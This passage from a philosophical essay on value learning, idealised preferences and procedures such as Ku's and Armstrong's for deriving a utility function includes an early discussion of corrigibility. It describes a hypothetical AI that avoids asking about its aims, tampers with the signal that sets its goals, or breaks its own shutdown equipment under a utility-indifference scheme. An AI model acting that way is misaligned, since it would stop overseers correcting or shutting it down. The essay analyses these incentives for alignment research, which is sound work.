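| Doesn't ask | ½ × 3 = 1.5 | ½ × 3 = 1.5 |

In the first column, the machine judges what it will later do by the aims it has now, and so it prefers not to ask. To avoid this, Armstrong gives each possible world w the utility

Σ P(u is correct | w) × u(w),

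where the sum is over all the candidate utility functions u. A cake in a world where the machine has learned that cakes are correct then gets full credit, and the machine asks.

Another loophole appears if the machine works out in advance that the answer will be "cake". Asking is then worth 1, because the machine would have to bake the cake. Not asking is still worth 1.5, so the machine prefers not to ask. Armstrong's solution is that the agent's present confidence in each utility function should equal the confidence it expects to have later, whatever it does. If the machine knows that the answer will be "cake", it should already be sure about cake, so it gains nothing by not asking.

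Even this condition isn't quite enough. Suppose the machine can make three of one thing but only one of the other, and doesn't yet know which is which. It expects to hear that the one that's harder to make is correct. Until it learns which is harder, it remains 50% confident in cake whether it listens or not, so it satisfies the condition. But it would rather not listen, because making one thing it knows is correct is worth 1, while making three things it is 50% confident in is worth 1.5. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact the machine might learn, such as that cakes are harder to make.

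Armstrong's conditions work well when the correct aim is a fact that the agent discovers and can't alter. But people develop some of their values by living in a certain way. The graduate who hesitated between pottery and law may expect to care deeply about pots if she becomes a potter, and about justice if she becomes a lawyer. Her choice affects how confident she will be in each aim, so she breaks Armstrong's rule. Few people would accuse her of cheating, though they might accuse the man who avoids his doctor. Anyone who wants a meta-utility function to allow her kind of growth and forbid his kind of evasion has to write the difference into it.

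One could instead try to make the agent not care whether its aims change. For the paperclip machine, we could add 6 to every score on the shutdown function. Adding a constant doesn't alter the preferences the function represents, and the machine's expected score is now 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. But circumstances change, so the machine has to keep recalculating this bonus. Arbital reports an objection from Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein to an early version of this idea. Suppose the machine could break its own shutdown equipment, reducing its expected score after a press from 4 to 0 before the bonus is added. The bonus would rise from 6 to 10 and exactly make up the loss, so the machine would have no reason to keep the equipment in working order.

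The machine's interest in its button is an example of a wider problem. *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes an agent whose aim depends on a signal it will receive later, which gives the agent a reason to tamper with the signal so that it gets the easier aim. Something similar can happen when one person tries to satisfy another. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* points out that if Ann prefers an apple to a banana, we could give her the apple or make her prefer the banana. If we care only that whatever preferences people have are satisfied, we should do whichever is easier, and making her like everything might be better still.

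### What a single scale leaves out

So far the parts of the structure have all been utility functions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that utility functions leave out much of what matters to people, however we combine them.

One of their complaints is about values that people can't put on a single scale. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she is likely to be poor, and moving to a country where she would be comfortable but have no political freedom. Like the graduate choosing between pottery and law, she may be unable to rank them, and no utility function can represent that. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley makes a related complaint about objectives that an agent must pursue together and can't reduce to one another, and connects this with several impossibility theorems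 in ethics.

Their other complaint, which I think goes deeper, would apply even to someone who could rank everything. A utility function records that one thing is better than another but not why. Suppose two men always order the vegetarian dish, one for his health and the other for the sake of animals. The same utility function could fit everything they have ordered. If a restaurant starts serving lab-grown steak, the second man may order it and the first may not. To predict this, or to advise either man, we need to know his reasons.

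One could try to include reasons by treating health and kindness to animals as features of each dish and giving each feature a weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see some merit in this but doubt that such features are always simple enough. For instance, to judge whether an action was helpful, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action made it easier. A weight for helpfulness also doesn't explain why someone values helpfulness that much.

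They propose describing a human decision in three stages, which they call Evaluate, Commensurate and Decide. The woman who might emigrate would first evaluate both countries separately for freedom, security and whatever else she cares about. She would then commensurate these judgements, weighing them against one another as far as she could in that context. She might give reasons for the trade-offs and leave some comparisons open. Finally, she would decide using a ranking that might still have gaps. They don't claim that people go through all three stages every time, since habit often replaces them. They offer the model as a description of people, not as a design for machines.

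This keeps far more of what a person cares about than a single number does. But most of the problems with combining utility functions reappear in the second stage. If the woman can compare freedom with security, we still need to know the rate at which she would trade one for the other, and if that rate varies with the context, her choices could form a cycle, as they did under Lockhart's method. If she can't compare them, the third stage has to produce a decision without a ranking, because she can't both stay and leave, and putting off the choice means staying for now.

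### Is it only a larger utility function?

A sceptic might ask why we need a meta-utility function. Suppose it determines what an agent prefers in every situation, and these preferences obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Then a single utility function represents them, as long as we describe outcomes in enough detail. In the cake example, the outcome can include who shot whom, so that cake is worth 8 if Oswald shot Kennedy and 10 if Kennedy shot Oswald. The paperclip machine has one utility function over outcomes that include whether anyone pressed its button. The smoker who wants to lose his craving has an ordinary ranking of three outcomes, some of which include a craving.

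The sceptic is right about these examples. Calling part of an agent's utility function "meta" doesn't give that part more authority or ground anything. If the woman with the farm adopts equal say because she doesn't want an unlikely theory to control her life, this is one more thing she wants, and we can ask what supports it.

However, not every structure reduces to a utility function in this way. One that leaves some options unranked breaks the completeness rule, so no utility function represents it. If a structure recommends Smith over Jones, Jones over Brown and Brown over Smith, no utility function over the three candidates represents it either. We could find one by describing each candidate together with the one he beat, as the stamp collector did with her stamps. But that would work for any agent, so we would then learn nothing about this one from the sceptic's claim.

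A structure may also be worth having even when it collapses into a utility function. Yudkowsky distinguishes the complexity of an aim from the complexity of a rule for finding it. A full list of what a person wants might fill a library, but the instruction to find out what she wants and do it is short, because most of the information is in her. In 2017 he thought nobody had yet turned any such instruction into a satisfactory procedure. Some attempts go into more detail, and we can't dismiss them just because they would produce a utility function if they succeeded.

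The structure also matters to a mentalist. Suppose two agents always give insects the same weight. The first gives them half the weight she would if she were sure that they suffer, because she is unsure and thinks she can never find out. The second is sure that insects suffer, but only half as much as the first thinks they might. The two make the same choices, but it would make sense to offer the first a new argument about insects, because she may be wrong to think that nothing could change her mind.

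The sceptic also asks how an agent should choose a meta-utility function. Suppose the woman with the farm is unsure whether to equalise the ranges of her utility functions or their variances. If she gives each method a weight and adds up the results, she needs a common scale for the methods, and she may be unsure how to choose that too. Yudkowsky reports that nobody had even begun to propose a way of learning the right rule at this higher level, apart from rewarding a program when people signal that it has got things right. But people make mistakes, and the program might interfere with their signals. It might also learn a rule that works only on a small scale, such as "whenever people smile, something good has happened".

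The series could stop at a rule that selects itself when applied to the choice between rules. This test excludes some rules. Suppose a man is 40% confident that he should always act on his favourite theory and 60% confident that he should weigh all his theories together. The first rule, applied to this choice, selects the second, so it fails the test. But many rules pass, including a counter-inductivist's method, and so would the rule of always doing what his grandfather would have done. At some point he has to use a rule without a further rule to support it, just as Hume's man has to stop giving reasons for hating pain.

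### Requirements that conflict

A meta-utility function for a human being, or for anyone who wanted to act on a human being's behalf, would have to do at least the following:

- put the candidate utility functions on a common scale, wherever it adds them up
- specify what counts as evidence that one of them is correct
- distinguish second-order preferences that should prevail from those that shouldn't
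- allow some changes of aim and exclude others, without giving the agent a reason to bring about whichever change is easiest to satisfy
- keep the reasons behind preferences, so that it can deal with new options
- leave a comparison open where the person can't make it, but still provide for choices that can't wait
- stop at some level without recommending its own replacement

These requirements are hard to meet together. Variance normalisation needs a number for every option on every theory, so we can't apply it directly to someone who finds freedom and security incomparable. We could fill the gaps with numbers, but then we would no longer be leaving her comparisons open. If we leave them open, we may have to give up weighing her theories by how confident she is in them, at least for the choices she finds hardest.

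Openness to changing one's aims conflicts with concern for where the change leads. An agent that cares which aims it will have later has a reason to steer the process, but without that concern it has no reason to prevent a bad result. Parents face a similar conflict when they want their daughter to form her own values but would mind if she joined a cult. They can say that the cult would manipulate her and her school doesn't, but both would change what she wants in ways she can't yet judge. To distinguish manipulation from education, her parents need some view about how people ought to form their values, and she may grow up to reject that view.

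## Would better information and reflection settle what a person prefers?

Parents who worry about a cult might appeal to what their daughter would want if she knew more about it and had thought for longer. Many philosophers have turned this idea into a test. They count a preference as well founded if the person would still have it under ideal conditions. Her idealised preference is what she would prefer under those conditions. The test appeals to Humeans because it lets them criticise a preference without supposing that anything is worth wanting regardless of people's attitudes. But they disagree about which conditions are ideal.

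### Facts, advisers and imagination

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt tests a desire by repeatedly exposing the person to relevant facts, as vividly as possible. He calls this cognitive psychotherapy, and he calls a desire irrational if it would not survive it. One of his examples is a rich man who still shuns luxuries. Suppose he learned to do so as a poor child. He knows he is rich now, so Hume could find no false belief. But if he vividly reminded himself of his wealth whenever he turned down a good meal, his reluctance might fade, and Brandt could then call it irrational. Brandt would have to call the reluctance rational if it never faded, regardless of how it began.

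Brandt can also criticise a fear of spiders in someone who knows they are harmless, which Hume could not. But dwelling on facts doesn't always improve a person. An honest official might start taking bribes if he pictured vividly enough what the money could buy, and few people would conclude that his honesty was irrational.

Peter Railton asks what a fully informed version of a person would want for the actual person. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk because it reminds him of home. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. If he knew everything about his condition, he would want his actual self to want water or some other clear drink.

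Railton has a person's fully informed self advise their actual self because the two have different needs. For example, a woman who wants to see a film needs to look up when it starts. As the blogger crazy88 and a co-author point out, her fully informed self already knows the time and so doesn't want to look it up, but would advise her to.

The adviser's knowledge may be of little use if it can't be shared. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that a person's informed self can't reasonably want her to have a desire that would be irrational for her. Whether the desire would be irrational depends on how she could acquire it, so the adviser is limited by what it could reliably tell her.

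In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis argues that something is a value if we would want to want it after imagining it as fully as possible. This doesn't require knowing every fact. A man deciding whether to become a father has to imagine accurately what fatherhood would be like, but he doesn't need to know chemistry.

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition applies the idea to humanity as a whole. He proposed it in 2004 as a way to give a very powerful AI its goals. The AI would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer growing up together. It would rely on the wishes that converge and fit together. Crazy88 and their co-author stress that Yudkowsky proposes a way to find out what people value, whereas Railton and others try to define what is good for a person. Yudkowsky's method can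 therefore be useful even if it is sometimes wrong or gives no answer, but a definition has to give a plausible answer in every case.

### Comparing lives that no one person could live

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that we can't make sense of the fully informed self that these theories need. In a later paper he gives the example of first kisses. To know exactly what each of your possible first kisses would be like, you might have to experience them all, but after one kiss, the next would no longer be your first. Whole lives raise the same problem. Someone who remembers being a rock star may be unable to experience life in a convent as a lifelong nun does.

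Sobel considers an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. But remembering a quiet life alongside a thousand exciting ones may be very different from living it. Sobel adds that the adviser might go mad, or might become so used to perfection that it would think its ordinary self better off dead.

Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995. According to a review by Norlin (1995), she points out that choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of ignoring them changes a person's tastes, unlike choosing peach ice cream over liquorice. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to be so "chameleon-like" that it had no personality of its own on which to base a preference. Rosati also doubts that the actual person would have reason to care what the adviser wants. Suppose a person without empathy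 lists her friends' faults to them. The adviser needs empathy to understand how the friends feel, but its concern for them may not matter to her.

Norlin replies that these objections apply only to full information, and that we could instead ask what a person would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing. *Against utilitarianism*, a blogger's reconstruction of Sobel's argument, similarly traces the problem to the assumption that an adviser must never make a mistake. It cites a thesis by Stephen Campbell, who would have the adviser compare lives two at a time and accept a roughly correct ranking.

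This is a good defence of idealisation as a method, since we take advice from imperfect people all the time. It is less helpful to someone who defines what is good for a person by the adviser's verdict. If nothing beyond that verdict makes one life better than another, a rough ranking has nothing to approximate. Someone who accepts this definition could say that some lives are neither better nor worse for a person than others, as pottery and law were for the graduate. She would then have to accept that even a perfect adviser might not settle many of a person's most important choices.

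Crazy88 and their co-author suggest replacing the single adviser with a parliament. Each member would be a version of the person who had developed differently, and the members would vote and trade votes. No member would need amnesia, but none would have lived all the lives either. If most possible lives would drive the person mad, members chosen at random might mostly be mad. The parliament would also have to weigh votes against one another, which raises the same difficulty as putting several utility functions on a common scale.

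### The order in which a person reflects

Even if a person could take in all the facts, the order in which they learned them might affect what they prefer. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do this to her too. She now considers reading it a kind of brainwashing, but afterwards she would say that it had opened her eyes.

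Even if her ideal self read everything, the order of reading could affect what she wanted, so two versions of her could know the same facts and want different things. If she read the novel first, she might read all the other books as an egoist and find nothing in them to change her mind, whereas if she read it last, she might be able to resist it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap in a person's preferences. Some gaps can be filled in only one way, perhaps because she has a settled preference that she hasn't yet discovered. Others can be filled in several ways, and some can't be filled at all. Reflection reveals what she prefers only if the gap is of the first kind. With the second kind, reflection may still give her a firm answer, which she could easily mistake for a discovery. In the auctions for hearing an unpleasant noise, bidders' prices stabilized,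 but at levels that depended on the number the experimenters had first mentioned.

Carlsmith's best reply on behalf of idealisation is to accept some disagreement among a person's possible ideal selves. Some men are bald, even though philosophers can't say exactly how few hairs make a man bald. Similarly, a person's ideal selves might disagree about how much art matters compared with friendship, but if nearly all of them agree that he shouldn't devote his life to eating bricks, he would be making a mistake if he did.

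But some possible process, such as rewiring his brain, would turn him into someone who loves eating bricks. To discount that self, we have to explain why it isn't one of his ideal selves. We can't say it has the wrong values, because his ideal selves are supposed to determine which values are right for him.

### Why improve on what people already want?

Enoch doubts that people who base value on attitudes are entitled to idealise those attitudes at all. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), he compares idealisation to making sure that a watch has a good battery. We have reason to check the battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, so the watch can be wrong. If its reading determined the time, it would always be right, and we would have no such reason to improve it. Likewise, if a woman's attitudes make things good for her, it is unclear why we shouldn't go by the attitudes she actually has.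 One answer is that people want things that would obviously be bad for them, such as marriage to an incompatible partner. But Enoch thinks that anyone who idealises just to avoid such results is adjusting the theory to fit a view about what is good for people.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers with the example of an ice cream tasting. To find out which flavour someone likes best, we might have her rinse her mouth between samples and try them in different orders. This helps her taste accurately what she is judging, without assuming that any flavour is the right one to like. Similarly, Sobel thinks we should inform people's desires because a desire based on a false picture isn't really for the thing as it is. The bride, for example, wants the marriage she imagines, which is quite different from the one she would have. Enoch wasn't persuaded and replied in *Idealizing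 Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's answer explains well why we should discount some of the desires people have, but it is harder to apply to desires they lack. He says he might benefit from eating pineapple if he would love it, even though he has no wish to try it. None of his existing desires rests on a false picture here. Perhaps he already wants to eat things he enjoys, but then pineapple is only a means to something he wants, and the information hasn't changed any ultimate preference. If tasting it would give him a new ultimate preference, we need to know why a preference he doesn't have should count.

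Sobel points out that people don't usually feel alienated from what they would want if they were better informed. For example, they happily ask locals which restaurants are good. This seems right for restaurants and pineapple. But the altruist feels alienated from what she would want if she read the egoist's novel, even though she may already know exactly what it says.

Sobel's answer also doesn't support everything that people have included in ideal conditions. The ideal self can have an accurate picture of the options without being calm, consistent or the kind of person one wishes to be. Carlsmith lists eight people whom idealisation is meant to help. Only one has straightforwardly made a mistake about how to get what he wants. He is trying to please a puppy that is really an unfeeling robot. Another would reject her passion for a cause if she knew that it came from a desire to impress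 a friend. We can say that she is mistaken only if we assume that this is a bad way to acquire a passion.

### Who chooses the ideal?

Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing an idealising procedure, and finds problems with each.

We might look for a procedure that is best for everyone, whatever their attitudes. Full information is the obvious candidate, since someone who had it would have nothing left to learn. But a mind that knew everything would hardly resemble a human being. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of tiny machines bouncing light off one another. Galaxy Joe says that this is a bit like happiness, that it probably isn't conscious, and that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has just become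 an alien. (Armstrong's own proposal for working out people's values avoids hypotheticals this distant.)

Even galaxy Joe, who knows all the facts, would have to decide what to do when his values conflicted. If ordinary facts can't settle what a person should want for its own sake, knowing all of them won't settle it either. He might have to choose between trusting a simple principle and trusting his intuitions about cases. In science, we can favour simple theories if they have tended to be true, but here we have no independent truth to check either method against. Someone who adds that an ideal self would be calm or empathetic relies on a view about which states of mind are good.

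Perhaps, then, each person's present attitudes should select the procedure. But a person may be torn between procedures, and telling her to choose by the best one is like telling a committee that disagrees about voting methods to vote by the best method. This approach also makes it impossible for her to choose badly. If she wanted to stop learning at eighteen and never reconsider anything, that would be her ideal procedure.

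We could avoid this by asking which procedure she would choose if she were idealised, but that depends on how we idealise her. We might accept any procedure that the person it produces would approve of. This excludes very little, because someone brainwashed into loving paperclips might be grateful for the brainwashing. We could add more checks, such as requiring that ten copies of her would reach the same conclusion after thinking for a thousand years, but it isn't clear why we should stop at ten copies or a thousand years.

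A reader of Carlsmith's essay suggests starting from the person as she is and taking small steps, each of which she approves before taking the next. She might begin by getting out of danger or learning some relevant facts. A sensible person would probably proceed this way, and it makes her less likely to become someone she can't recognise. But the reader admits that even the simplest steps involve values. If her desires conflict, an early step may strengthen one of them and give it more influence over every later step.

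Carlsmith concludes that a person's ideal selves are only possible advisers, and that she has to choose which to listen to. A friend of his worried that his own ideal self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith thinks the friend could refuse to follow that self. On his view, choices like this partly create a person's values and don't have to match any standard.

This resembles Chang's view of commitment, which Carlsmith draws on, but Chang holds that commitments can create reasons only where other reasons leave a choice open. Carlsmith would let a person reject an ideal self even if every procedure led to it. He then has to explain how such a choice differs from a whim, and he says he has no worked-out answer. But the friend had a basis for his refusal, since he already cared about not being cruel. Refusing could express one of his present values without creating a new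 one.

### Would everyone come to want the same things?

Some of these problems would matter less if all reasonable procedures led everyone to the same preferences. Michael Smith, who defended the Humean theory of motivation, argues in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that we assume this kind of agreement when we talk about reasons. On his view, when we say there is a reason to do something in certain circumstances, we mean that we would all want it done in those circumstances if we were fully rational. He concludes that if fully rational people would want different things, there are no such reasons.

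One of Smith's arguments is that people who disagree about reasons think they are disagreeing about a single question and expect discussion to help. Another is that if a fully rational person's desires still depended on the desires she happened to start with, they would be arbitrary, and an arbitrary desire can't justify anything. Smith also thinks debate has already brought people closer to agreement, for example about slavery.

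The argument about arbitrariness moves too quickly from one sense of the word to another. A woman's love of cold showers may be contingent, but it can still give her a reason to take one. Smith can answer that her tastes are part of her circumstances, and that all rational people would want a person with those tastes to have cold showers. But Caligula could say the same about his taste for torture. Smith has to explain why all rational people would make allowances for the showers and not for the torture, and it is hard to see how he could do this by appealing to consistency and information.

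The history of moral argument isn't strong evidence that all rational beings would agree, either. Human beings have similar bodies and nearly all of them care about other people, so discussion might lead them to agree even if it would leave a different kind of creature unmoved. People have also changed their minds for reasons other than argument. In *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, the philosopher Laurent Jaffro makes a different objection. He argues that responding to a moral reason isn't like seeing a colour, because a responsible person judges the reason in light of many other moral considerations.

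Smith's view also implies that if a coherent Caligula could be fully informed and fully rational, his disagreement would be enough to show that the rest of us have no reason to avoid cruelty. That is much harder to believe than that Caligula has no such reason. It seems better to say, as Street's constructivism does, that a reason can hold for some people and not for others.

Coherent extrapolated volition requires much less agreement, because it concerns only humans and relies on the wishes they would come to share. But it could provide little guidance on questions where they would still disagree.

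### From complete agreement to none

Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* (2014) lists six views about how far values might converge and why. Each view has different implications for whether an ultimate preference is arbitrary.

| What might be true | What follows for ultimate preferences |
|---|---|
| 1. There are facts about what everyone should prefer, and most intelligent beings come to share those preferences. | They can have grounds, and reflection usually corrects mistaken ones. |
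| 2. There are such facts, but they move only part of each mind. | They can have grounds, but people may keep mistaken ones after reflecting. |
| 3. There are no such facts, but there are right and wrong ways to turn emotions and conflicting intuitions into preferences. | People may rightly end up with different ones, but can make mistakes in forming them. |
| 4. There are no facts of either kind, but each person's reflection leads to one result. | They depend on a person's psychology, but she can criticise her present ones by that result. |
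| 5. Reflection leads the same person to different results, perhaps depending on whether she had coffee first. | Where the results differ, none of them is what she really prefers. |
| 6. There are no normative facts, even about what is rational. | No preference is irrational, even one that forms part of a circle. |

The list shows that whether intelligent beings agree on a preference is separate from whether the preference has grounds. One of Wei Dai's readers points out that intelligent beings might all come to hate pain because they evolved under similar conditions. Their agreement then wouldn't show that pain is bad. Under the list's second possibility, pain could be bad even if some of them still loved it.

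The third and fourth possibilities are easy to confuse. Suppose a man reflects for as long as he likes, in any order, and always ends up loving pain. Under the fourth, he really does value pain and his preference can't be criticized further, whereas under the third he might have reached it by a wrong method. Wei Dai thinks Yudkowsky's view is closest to the third or perhaps the fourth.

One person's preferences may also belong in different rows. Hume's man would probably go on hating pain whatever he read and in whatever order, so this preference can survive reflection even if no independent fact supports it. But how much he should give up for strangers might depend on whether he read the egoist's novel at twenty or at sixty. If so, he could reach an answer about strangers by reflecting, but that wouldn't show he had preferred it all along.

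## How could an agent's values be worked out from its brain or its judgements?

Anyone who wants to write down what a person values has to decide where to start and which changes of mind to count. June Ku and Stuart Armstrong have each described a procedure for producing a utility function that an AI could act on, in enough detail to show where these decisions come in. Ku starts from the causal workings of a brain, and Armstrong starts from people's judgements about what would be better or worse. Neither relies on behaviour alone, since Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any behaviour is compatible with any aim.

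### Finding beliefs and desires in a brain

Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the brains in it. The model shows how each brain state leads to the next but doesn't label any state as a belief or a desire. Ku wrote the procedure as a computer program, partly to avoid vagueness, and later summarised it in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019).

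The first step is to find a decision algorithm that the brain carries out, meaning a mathematical description of an agent with beliefs, preferences and ways of deciding. This requires a translation from brain states to states of the algorithm that stays accurate as both change. Suppose it translates a woman's brain state as "wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen", and the algorithm goes from there to "decides to go to the kitchen". Physical causes must then bring her brain to a state that translates as "decides to go to the kitchen". This must hold for every input her brain could receive, including inputs it never actually receives.

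Many translations could pass, so Ku adds further standards. The best algorithm summarises the brain's causal behaviour briefly, has beliefs that obey the rules of probability, chooses sensible means to its ends, and explains as much of the brain as possible. Like Lewis's principle of charity, these standards favour interpretations in which people make sense.

They also seem to exclude most of the strange accounts of the man who runs on dry days, as Lewis's principles do. For example, if he simply wanted to do whatever he does, a description of his wants would be about as long as a description of his actions, so it would summarise very little. But he might want to be ill and mistakenly believe that running causes illness, which would give him a good reason to run. To exclude that account, we need to know what his thoughts are about.

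Ku's second step therefore assigns meanings to the brain's symbols. The simplest symbols refer to the brain's own sensory states, and Ku defines the others in terms of these, using logic and causal relations. "Illness", for example, might mean whatever causes certain aches and fevers. If the man expects fewer aches when he runs, he doesn't believe that running makes him ill.

One reader objected that the inside of a brain may not be enough to work out a person's values. We can't tell from a thermostat alone whether its switch turns on a heater or an air conditioner, and a person's desires may also depend on what is outside her. Ku replies that what is in the brain determines what a symbol would refer to in each possible world, and the actual world then determines what it does refer to. This also explains how "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" can differ in meaning even if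 they refer to the same animals.

### Which changes of mind to count

People decide what to value as well as what to do. A woman might think that she should give up any value that rests on prejudice. Ku represents such standards with higher-order utility functions. The woman's "rational utility function" is the one she would arrive at if she followed her own standards better. Ku doesn't prescribe these standards, but suspects that most people's amount to some form of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her principles and her judgements about cases until they agree.

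Ku first tried to extract these standards from the brain and apply them directly, but came to think that brains are too messy for this. The final version simulates every way the person might continue and combines the utility functions these possible future selves end up with. A future self counts for more if it is likely, if its decisions about what to value satisfy the person's standards, and if its values changed only because of those standards. Ku calls this last property agential identity, and it guards against the drift into someone else's values that a long simulation could otherwise produce.

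Suppose the altruist who might read a novel that turns its readers into egoists has three possible futures. We multiply each future's scores, which are invented here, to find how much that future should count.

| Future | Likelihood | Meets her standards | Agential identity | Share of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks carefully about her values | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 67.5% |
| Drifts along with her friends | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 29% |
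| Reads the novel | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3% |

The careful self has the most influence, although the altruist will probably drift. The egoist mostly meets the altruist's standards but has almost no influence, because she is an unlikely future self and the novel, rather than those standards, changed her values.

A reader of Ku's outline asked how to tell a distortion from a value, since one person's bias may be another's taste, and much of what makes people different comes from such influences. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's higher-order standards. This definition is clear, but it may count too many changes as distortions. Someone who grew to love string quartets by hearing them for years may not have applied any standard, so her love seems to be a distortion unless she already approved of acquiring tastes this way. The definition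 may also miss some distortions. If the altruist thinks she should adopt whatever outlook a great novel gives her, and one turns her into an egoist, the change satisfies her standards and so doesn't count as a distortion.

### What Ku conceded

Ku's procedure combines rankings of outcomes. A reader asked how it would choose between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. That choice depends on how much better one outcome is than another, which a ranking doesn't include. If someone ranks tea first, coffee second and water third, we still don't know how far coffee falls below tea. Ku called the question a "nice catch" and agreed that the rankings would have to cover gambles.

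The same reader pointed out that the result can depend on how finely we divide the outcomes. Suppose two possible future selves rank four uses for a legacy:

- school, library, hospital, park
- hospital, park, school, library

If each option gets a point for every option it beats, the school and the hospital tie with 4 points each. If we count two kinds of library, which each self ranks equally, the school gets 6 points because it beats both kinds on both lists, while the hospital gets 5. If we count two kinds of park instead, the hospital wins by 6 to 5. Ku replied that the initial version assumes that somebody, perhaps an oracle, has supplied the right way of dividing up the world.

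Nobody could run the program on a real brain. Ku measures compression by Kolmogorov complexity, which no computer can calculate exactly. Ku thinks the rest of the program is computable but would take an astronomical amount of time. Only about 42% of the program's procedures had automated tests, mostly the easier ones, and Ku expected the others to contain bugs. Ku thinks of the program as a framework in which other people could replace any part they disagree with.

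### Judgements in ordinary situations

Armstrong set out his procedure in a research agenda in 2019. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which an AI does most of the inferring but people choose the assumptions. His main assumption is that a person's preferences are judgements she makes within her own mental models. If she looks down an alley and thinks it would be bad to get mugged there, she is comparing two situations that differ in one respect. Armstrong calls this a partial preference. He admits that nothing about the universe requires this definition of preferences.

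People don't make enough of these judgements to cover everything, so Armstrong adds the ones they would make if someone asked them a short question. Longer questions are dangerous because they can lead people to endorse almost anything. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018), which gives an earlier version of the procedure, he considers a man who has never thought about liposuction. The man will oppose it if he first hears that "lazy people can cheat" by having it, but support it if he first hears that "efficient people can optimise" with it. Armstrong proposed averaging over the ways the man's view might develop if the AI didn't steer him.

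Armstrong's later restriction to short questions separates him from most people who idealise preferences. What the man would think after a thousand years of reflection doesn't count, unless he already wants it to. But Armstrong does correct false beliefs. If the man wants to marry someone only because he thinks it will make him happy and respected, the AI should help him become happy and respected, and discourage the marriage if it wouldn't achieve that.

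Each judgement also has a strength. *Toy model piece 5: combining partial preferences* suggests how to combine judgements that don't fit together. If w is the strength of a judgement that X is better than Y, we look for the utility function u that minimises

Σ (w − (u(X) − u(Y)))²,

where the sum is over all of the person's judgements. In other words, the gaps between utilities should be as close as possible to the strengths of the judgements.

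This gives one way to repair circular preferences. Suppose you prefer a full professorship (A) to an associate professorship (B) with strength 1, and B to an assistant professorship (C) with strength 1, but you prefer C to A with strength 4 because C pays much better. The best fit gives A a utility of 0, B 1 and C 2, so you should take C, the best-paid job. If all three strengths were 1, the jobs would get equal utilities. This method requires knowing how strong the preferences are, which would be hard to measure. The measured strengths might depend on the wording of the question, as the prices people put on chocolates do.

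### Adding scores and raising the lowest

Suppose the AI now has one utility function for each thing a person cares about. Armstrong at first added them up, giving more weight to stronger preferences. He later decided that adding suits only some preferences. He values reducing both poverty and the risk of human extinction, and wouldn't mind working on only one if that did the most good. But he also values being generous and reading interesting books, and he would object if he never did one of them again. He thinks many preferences about what kind of person to be are like these last two.

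For these, he suggests something like a smooth minimum, which depends mostly on the lowest score. If G is a person's score for generosity and R is her score for reading, and both matter equally, the smooth minimum is

(e^(−G) × G + e^(−R) × R) / (e^(−G) + e^(−R)).

Suppose a woman has five free evenings a week. Each evening of volunteering adds 3 to her generosity score, and each evening of reading adds 2 to her reading score.

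| Evenings volunteering | Generosity | Reading | Sum | Smooth minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 11 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 12 | 2 | 14 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0.0 |

If we add the scores, she should volunteer every evening and never read. If we use the smooth minimum, she should volunteer for two evenings and read for three.

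The smooth minimum seems closer to how people live, but it requires more information than addition does. If we subtract 5 from all her reading scores, the best choice under addition is still to volunteer every evening. Under the smooth minimum, it is now to volunteer for only one evening, because the lower reading scores mean she should spend more time reading. Yet subtracting a constant doesn't change the preferences a utility function represents. So the smooth minimum requires a common zero for the two functions as well as a common unit. Armstrong suggests basing the zero on what the person regards as normal.

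Giving a preference more weight can also lead her to act on it less. If we double her original reading scores, she should read every evening under addition, but one evening less than before under the smooth minimum, because each evening of reading now adds more to her reading score. Armstrong therefore proposes to make a preference more important by lowering its zero rather than by increasing its weight.

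In *Relative exchange rate between preferences* (2019), Armstrong says the ideal is to copy how people actually make trade-offs, instead of choosing a formula in advance. We could ask the woman how much reading she would give up for another evening of volunteering, first when she never volunteers and then when she already volunteers four times a week. If her answer stays the same, addition describes her well. If she becomes less willing to give up reading as she does less of it, something like a smooth minimum fits better. This leaves more of the decision to her, but it requires her judgements about lives quite unlike her own. Armstrong gives less weight to judgements about unfamiliar situations because they are less reliable.

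### Preferences about preferences

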